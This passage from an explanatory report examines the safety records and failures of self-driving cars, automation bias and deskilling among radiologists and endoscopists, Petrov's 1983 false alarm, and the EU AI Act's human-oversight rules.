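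The NTSB named the operator's distraction, a common lapse in people who supervise machines, as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing factor. The Volvo's own emergency braking system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with that system on. The car avoided the woman in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot prevent a collision.

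### Waymo's crash record

Unlike Uber's prototype, which had a person at the wheel, Waymo's taxis carry passengers without a driver. They have driven far enough to allow a comparison with human drivers.

In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund, compared about 50 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin with 222 billion miles that people drove in the same places over the same period. Companies had to report even minor scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported, so the researchers judged from each company report whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. They counted a crash in which an airbag went off, for example, but not one in which a person complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22%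 of the 736 crashes that remained after they cleaned the data met this standard.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes. That is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers, who would have had about 200 over the same distance. A count of 64 typically varies by about 8 through chance, which cannot explain the gap. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven too little for a reliable figure. Deciding which crashes to count also required judgment. People often fail to report crashes that they should, so the human rate is probably too low and Waymo's advantage may be larger than 68%. But the human average includes drunk and drowsy drivers, and Waymo's advantage over sober, attentive drivers would be smaller.

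Waymo's own research supports the same conclusion. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with human rates for eleven types of crash. The peer-reviewed study found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments*.

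According to newer figures on Waymo's safety page, its cars had driven about 221 million miles without a driver by March 2026, with a serious-injury crash rate 94% below the human rate, or 47 fewer crashes. That implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. Because the count is so small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, which is still large.

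### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and must stay stopped until the bus is ready to move. In September 2025, some of Waymo's cars began to stop or slow down for such buses and then drive on too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, attributes the fault to a software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The software has features that keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car moved off.

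The cars had detected the buses, so better detection would not have helped. They wrongly predicted what the buses would do next, as in the example of the ball. Because Waymo had sent the faulty release to its whole fleet, the error could endanger people on many roads at once, whereas one careless driver endangers only the people on one road.

Waymo updated the software in all the cars by 17 November and formally recalled 3,067 of them in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

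In a later case with a different cause, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) notes that six vehicles passed the bus. The other five were ordinary passenger vehicles, and four of them passed before the Waymo car did. Waymo's claim to do better than people is therefore not absurd, but one bus stop is little evidence of how often either kind of driver breaks the rule.

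In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations NHTSA identified came after the update. The Austin district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car started moving again while a pupil was crossing the street, and schools in Atlanta had recorded six. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. NHTSA is also investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

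Rivers (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand. Closed lanes and hand signals are rare and vary from place to place, so they are typical cases of distribution shift.

### Tesla in glare and dust

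Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to supervise it. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and FSD relies on cameras alone. Because glare, fog and dust can degrade the cameras' view, Tesla added software that is meant to detect reduced visibility and warn the driver.

NHTSA is investigating whether that warning works. It opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and moved to an engineering analysis in March 2026, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, including one that was fatal and one that injured someone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) found that in the crashes it reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or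 gave no alert until immediately before impact. In some of these crashes, the software also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started improving the warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March, NHTSA did not know which cars had the improved system. Tesla has also said that its cameras can now count photons directly, which it claims eliminates the problem of glare.

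Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not show whether FSD is more dangerous than a human driver in fog, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far the cars drove in such conditions. There may also be more than nine, since Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently. The agency is examining six further incidents. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for mileage in each driving mode and for everything connected with an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". The title is suggestive, but NHTSA has not published the document. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to finish some of its answers. The investigation was still open in early December.

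### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Waymo's cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has repeatedly defended using cameras alone. According to an AI-written summary of the dispute in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, by the Chinese motoring account 试驾备忘录 (2026), his main argument is that when two sensors disagree, the software has to decide which to trust, and this ambiguity is more dangerous than relying on one sensor. Tesla tried a high-resolution radar in some of its cars and dropped it, on the grounds that it added more noise than information. Tesla can also train its software on video from millions of cars, and people drive with eyes alone.

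The case for extra sensors is that they fail in different conditions. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark, and radio waves pass through fog and dust that block a camera's view. Many Chinese carmakers fit lidar as a backup for this reason, and its price has fallen far enough for some of their cheaper models to include it. A short calculation shows what a second sensor is worth. If a camera's distance estimates have a typical error $\sigma_c$ and a radar's have an unrelated error $\sigma_r$, the best combination of the two has an error of

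$$\sigma_{\text{both}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\sigma_c^2 + 1/\sigma_r^2}}$$

Suppose the camera is typically off by 1 metre in clear weather and by 50 metres in fog, and the radar by 5 metres in both. The best combination of the two is off by 0.98 metres in clear weather, hardly better than the camera alone, but by about 5 metres in fog, a tenth of the camera's error. Adding a noisier sensor never makes the best combination worse.

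This answers the complaint about noise, but only if the software correctly estimates how reliable each sensor is at that moment and matches both readings to the same object. If it matches a radar echo from a road sign to the lane ahead, the car may brake unnecessarily. Musk's objection is strongest here, and the Tempe crash partly supports it. Uber's radar estimated the woman's speed 5.6 seconds before impact. When the lidar relabelled her as an unknown object 0.4 seconds later, the software no longer had a speed for her. Having more sensors did not save her, because the software combined their readings badly. Uber later changed how the software combined the readings and made it keep each object's history, without having to remove any sensor.

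Musk wrote privately that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but that no good enough radar existed, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which summarises Electrek's reporting. Such radars are now widely available.

Waymo's cars differ from Tesla's in much more than their sensors, including where they are allowed to drive, so Waymo's low crash rate does not settle the dispute. A fairer test would run the same cars with and without radar in fog and low sun. The Tesla investigation may produce a similar comparison, since NHTSA has asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how its performance compared across versions.

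### Judging by the outcome

A radiologist can look at a mammogram for as long as necessary, and detectives had weeks to check the matches that led to the arrests of Angela Lipps and Robert Dillon. In Tempe, less than six seconds passed between the first detection and the impact. Remote workers can help only when a car has time to wait, and the remote worker in Michigan gave the wrong answer. In driving, nobody can review each judgment in time, so the practical alternative is to count what happens over millions of miles.

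The rarer an outcome is, the more miles it takes to show that self-driving cars cause it less often than human drivers do. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would have a 5% chance ($e^{-3}$) of driving 300 million miles without one, so a fleet would need to drive about that far without a fatal crash to show convincingly that it was safer. Waymo has reported driving over 4 million miles a week, and at that rate 300 million miles would take about 75 weeks. Crashes that cause serious injuries are much more common. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers have one about every 4 million miles, so evidence about them accumulates much faster.

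The company would replace its software many times during those 75 weeks, so a good safety record would mostly reflect older versions. Waymo had an excellent record when it released the software that caused the school bus violations. Crash counts would not have revealed that fault, because no car hit anyone. Waymo found it by monitoring its cars on the road, and Austin's school buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing them.

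IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because Waymo voluntarily shares its mileage and its competitors do not. Tesla publishes its own safety figures, but the Office of Senator Markey objects that the company receives no data from crashes severe enough to destroy a car's communication system. If so, the worst crashes would be the most likely to go unrecorded in Tesla's figures.

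## Does a person who checks the machine catch its mistakes?

A person who checks software catches some of its mistakes, but often fewer than the same person would catch by judging the image alone. In one experiment, radiologists found 71% of a set of cancers without help, but only 39% after software had failed to mark them. People also reject correct advice from software. How well the check works depends largely on whether the person forms an opinion before seeing the software's answer.

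### What a second reader can add

Suppose a radiologist and a program each miss 20% of cancers. If their misses are unrelated, they both miss only 4% of cancers (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss exactly the same cancers, the pair still misses 20%. Real pairs fall in between. With a kappa of 0.5, the pair behaves as if one reader copied the other on half the cancers, so together they miss 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12%.

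A second reader also adds false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1.5% of healthy women, and the clinic calls back every woman whom either of them flags, the rate rises to 1 − 0.985², or about 3%, when their false alarms are unrelated. These are the results for 10,000 women, of whom 60 have cancer:

| Readers | Cancers found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, or two with identical mistakes | 48 | 149 | 24% |
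| Two, with a kappa of 0.5 | 53 | 223 | 19% |
| Two, with unrelated mistakes | 58 | 296 | 16% |

Many screening programmes limit the extra false alarms by having the radiologists discuss cases on which they disagree.

In theory, a program should make a better partner than an equally accurate second person. In tests with photographs of objects, most networks shared fewer mistakes with people than people shared with one another. But the table's figures are for two readers who each judge every image separately. A person who looks only at the program's alarms can remove false ones but cannot find a cancer that the program missed. If that person wrongly dismisses 20% of the correct alarms, the pair finds only 64% of cancers, compared with 80% for the program alone.

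### When the machine is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against one's own evidence or without checking. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested it in 2023 on 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

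| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm compared with reading alone, because correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the first column. An unsure reader can also reasonably rely on a system that is usually right, though this will sometimes lead to mistakes. But after the first ten cases, this system was wrong 30% of the time, and many of the radiologists did not adjust.

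AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026. Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues had ten radiologists read mammograms without help and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI program. The final analysis covered 60 exams, including 14 cancers that the program had missed. The radiologists' median sensitivity on those 14 cancers was 71% without the program and 39% with it.

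False alarms did not cause the same harm. On 14 healthy exams that the program had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without the program to 39% with it. One explanation is that the program showed a score with each mark, and low scores may have reassured the readers. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers flagged a spot when working alone. The program marked three spots on it, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and only two readers flagged anything when they saw these marks.

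Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly less attention to the cancers that the program had missed. Readers made 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47, and held each for 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These differences seem too small to explain a 32-point fall. The readers probably saw much the same things but took the absence of a mark as evidence that the unmarked areas were harmless.

The study was small, every reader used the program in the later round, and 40 of the 60 exams showed cancer, compared with about six in 1,000 in ordinary screening, so the percentages may not apply to a clinic. They do show how many more cancers could go undetected when a second opinion is lost. Suppose a program misses 20% of cancers and a radiologist confirms all those it marks. If the radiologist finds 71% of the cancers the program missed, 5.8% of all cancers go undetected. If the radiologist finds only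 39%, 12.2% go undetected, about the same as with two readers with a kappa of 0.5.

Chen's team advises developers to set thresholds so that the software misses fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. But more marks also increase the median reading time, from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

False alarms can mislead less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. When software wrongly marked a scan, the share of inexperienced readers' ratings that were "unremarkable" fell from 63% to 23%. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings.

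Warning people may not be enough to make them catch a system's mistakes. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

Experiments last hours or days, but radiologists may use the same program for years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive findings, while others rejected almost none.

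This trend could mean that the radiologists had learned to trust a good program, or that they had stopped checking it. The answer depends on how many of the alarms were correct. If 80% were, an ideal checker would reject 20%, so the radiologists began by rejecting some correct alarms and ended by accepting some false ones. If 90% were, their judgment improved. Patient mortality did not change while the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. This is somewhat reassuring, but deaths depend on much besides how scans are read, so a modest rise in errors might not affect them noticeably.

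### When the machine is right

People can also fail to use good advice. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (2025) tested software that looks for a dangerous bowel obstruction in children's X-rays. The software found 81.7% of the cases. Three radiologists found 49.7% without it and 47.6% with it, so its correct alarms did not help them find more cases. They did use it to rule the condition out, and the share of children without the obstruction whom they correctly cleared rose from 77.1% to 93%. Much of that gain came from one radiologist who had raised many false alarms when working alone.

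In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) examined why this happens. They paid 227 radiologists to judge past chest X-rays, showing them the X-ray alone or adding a program's estimated probabilities, the patient's history, or both. Five experienced chest specialists supplied the reference answers. The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, although seeing the patient's history did.

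The radiologists were not ignoring the program, because their own estimates moved towards it. They improved when it was very confident and got worse when it was unsure. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues used a model of how people combine evidence. A simplified version is

$$\text{odds of disease} = \text{prior odds} \times E_{\text{own}} \times \left(E_{\text{AI}}\right)^{w}$$

Each $E$ is the strength of a piece of evidence, which is how many times more likely that evidence is in a sick patient than in a healthy one. The exponent $w$ is the weight the person gives the program's evidence. Someone who treats it like their own evidence has $w = 1$, someone who underweights it has $w < 1$, and someone who overweights it has $w > 1$.

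Suppose the odds of disease start even, the radiologist's evidence is 1/3, which points away from disease, and the program's is 9. If the two are independent, the odds are 3 to 1, a 75% chance of disease. A radiologist who gives the program's evidence a weight of 0.5 gets $1/3 \times \sqrt{9} = 1$, a 50% chance, and may send a sick patient home.

The radiologists also treated the program's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. If a radiologist and a program both react to the same shadow, each with evidence of 4, multiplying the two gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If the program detected nothing that the radiologist had not, the correct odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone could never make the program's help harmful, but that counting shared evidence twice can.

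These results seem to conflict with those of Dratsch and colleagues, whose radiologists trusted the software too much. The difference is partly in the advice, since Dratsch and colleagues gave a single category and first showed ten correct examples, while Agarwal and colleagues gave probabilities. The same person can also make both errors, and may follow wrong advice on one scan and reject correct advice on the next. Averages over many people hide such differences. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Neither years of experience, nor specialty, nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted who would benefit, so a hospital cannot rely on seniority to decide who should use the software.

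One way to avoid these errors is to combine the judgments with a formula. In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (2018), Phillips and colleagues tested people who compare faces for a living, students and other groups on difficult pairs of photographs. The best of four programs, developed between 2015 and 2017, scored above the median forensic examiner. But individual scores ranged from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 100%, according to UNSW (2018), the Australian university where one of the researchers worked. Courts commonly hear from only one examiner, so a verdict could depend on which examiner testifies.

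Averaging the ratings of several examiners was much more accurate than relying on one. Averaging one examiner's rating with the best program's rating was more accurate than averaging the ratings of two examiners. Each examiner had rated the pairs without seeing the program's answer, so the program could not influence them, and nobody had to decide how far to trust it.

### Do people lose the skill to check?

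Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability after working with automated help. It would slowly weaken human checks, even where people were initially good at them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at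 least one adenoma.

| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with the software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with the software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The six-point drop in examinations without the software (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software and paid less attention without it.

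Critics offered other explanations. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that busier, more tired doctors might have found less. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise to the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from earlier ones. They were slightly younger, which lowers detection, but more of them were men, which raises it.

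*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of advanced adenomas did not fall, and the fall in adenomas per examination was not statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Detection rates fell most at two of the four centres, where they had been unusually high at the start, so some of the drop may be a return to normal after a lucky period.

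The third row of the table shows that detection with the software on was also lower than the doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. A loss of skill could cause this if the software made up for only part of the loss, but so could a change in patients or workload that affected examinations both with and without the software. The study cannot show which explanation is right. In a reply to critics, the researchers called the work hypothesis-generating.

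Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits. A reading comprehension experiment supports the idea that such effects can come from lower effort. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered questions, about half of them with an AI assistant. After the researchers took the assistant away, its former users skipped more of the last three problems and solved 76% of them, compared with 89% for the others. People don't forget how to read that quickly, so the former users had probably become less willing to try.

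A Norwegian trial from June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using detection software. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

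| Doctors | Before | With software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and made no significant difference to the others. Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before using it. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

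This does not refute the Polish result, because the Polish doctors worked without the software only on some days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The trial also has weaknesses that could hide a loss. The less experienced doctors took part for many months and would have improved anyway, their patients in the last phase were older, and three of these doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. Doctors also judged the size of polyps by eye. For the experienced doctors, the plausible change in the odds of finding a polyp ranges from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. This range excludes the Polish study's best estimate, a 31% fall, but allows for a smaller loss.

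Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, argue that losing some skill need not be harmful, because a doctor who relies on software to spot polyps can give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to remove. They consider this reliance unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is off or wrong. They recommend that doctors practise regularly with the software off, and that hospitals separately record how well doctors perform with and without it. Separate records would be useful whoever is right about deskilling, since a hospital that measures only the combined result cannot tell whether its doctors could still catch an error.

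### Stanislav Petrov's decision

Supporters of human oversight often cite the events of 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow that monitored Oko, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites, when an alarm sounded shortly after midnight. The system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Petrov's orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, according to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster. Relations between the two superpowers were unusually tense, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

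Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* gives his reasons. He expected a real first strike to involve a huge number of missiles, not five. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off cloud tops. His superiors later reprimanded him for not recording everything in his logbook.

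Physics Today calls the decision a hunch and notes that ground radar would not have detected the missiles until minutes later, so the lack of a radar detection was weak evidence at first. The number of missiles was stronger evidence because Petrov knew how a nuclear war would begin, not because he had a better look at the satellite data. A doctor who knows a patient's history has the same kind of advantage over a program that has only the scan.

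The case shows that a person can correctly overrule a machine under great pressure, but not how often people do so. Someone who caught only one such error in 40 would still have had a 2.5% chance of catching this one, so a single success rules out very little. The case also involved only a false alarm. An officer who dismissed every alarm would have made the same decision that night, but would have failed in a real attack. Judging how good a checker is requires cases in which the machine was right as well as cases in which it was wrong.

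### Four ways to divide the work

A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, warns that recent studies cast doubt on the assumption that a person and a program will catch each other's errors. How often they do so depends partly on the order in which they work.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Which of the machine's misses the person can catch |
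|---|---|---|
| Machine first | Sees the image with the machine's answer | Any, but automation bias reduces the number |
| Person first | Decides, then sees the machine's answer and may change the decision | Any that the person would find alone |
| Machine as triage | Sees only the cases that the machine passes on | None among the cases it clears |
| Machine alone | Monitors results over many cases | None at the time |

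Showing the machine's answer first is quick, and most of the radiologists in these experiments worked that way. Having the person judge first protects the independence that the arithmetic of two readers assumes, but the person must then read every image in full. This order also lets a hospital measure how the software's advice changes doctors' answers. Suppose a doctor is right on 80 of 100 scans before seeing the advice and on 86 afterwards. The records might show that the doctor corrected ten mistakes and changed four right answers to wrong ones. If the doctor had seen the advice from the start, the hospital would know only the 86. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) analyses seven clinical studies in which the person judged first, which made it possible to record such changes.

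With this order, a doctor can still abandon a correct first answer, or skim the scan expecting the software to catch anything important. In a study that Budzyń and colleagues cite, readers of mammograms detected fewer cancers merely because they expected computer support.

Triage saves the most human time of the arrangements that keep people involved, and it suits cases that are easy for the machine. The MASAI trial combined triage with the machine-first arrangement. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which arrangement would work best for their chest X-rays, given both accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time. For most patients, the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the program alone. Far more patients would benefit from a radiologist using the program if radiologists correctly combined its output with their own evidence, so training might change which arrangement is best.

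Letting a machine work alone makes sense if it is much more accurate than people, or if no one has time to check it, as in a moving car.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system.

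The rule is stricter for software that identifies people at a distance, such as live face recognition. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities if they consider this requirement disproportionate.

These duties do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but earlier that summer the EU postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

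- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include identifying people at a distance.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, which include medical devices.

The delay happened partly because the standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the postponement does not change the duty of human oversight for the Annex III uses. In the legal commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the amendments largely cosmetic and says the EU has mainly given itself more time.

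The experiments suggest that awareness is the weakest part of these duties, since clinicians followed wrong advice even from a system they knew to be unreliable. Requiring two people to confirm a face match is more promising, but only if they use different evidence. Two officers who compare the same blurred photograph with the same lookalike will tend to make the same mistake. The Act sets no minimum share of a system's errors that its overseers must catch, so a hospital or police force could formally meet the requirement with overseers who catch very few.
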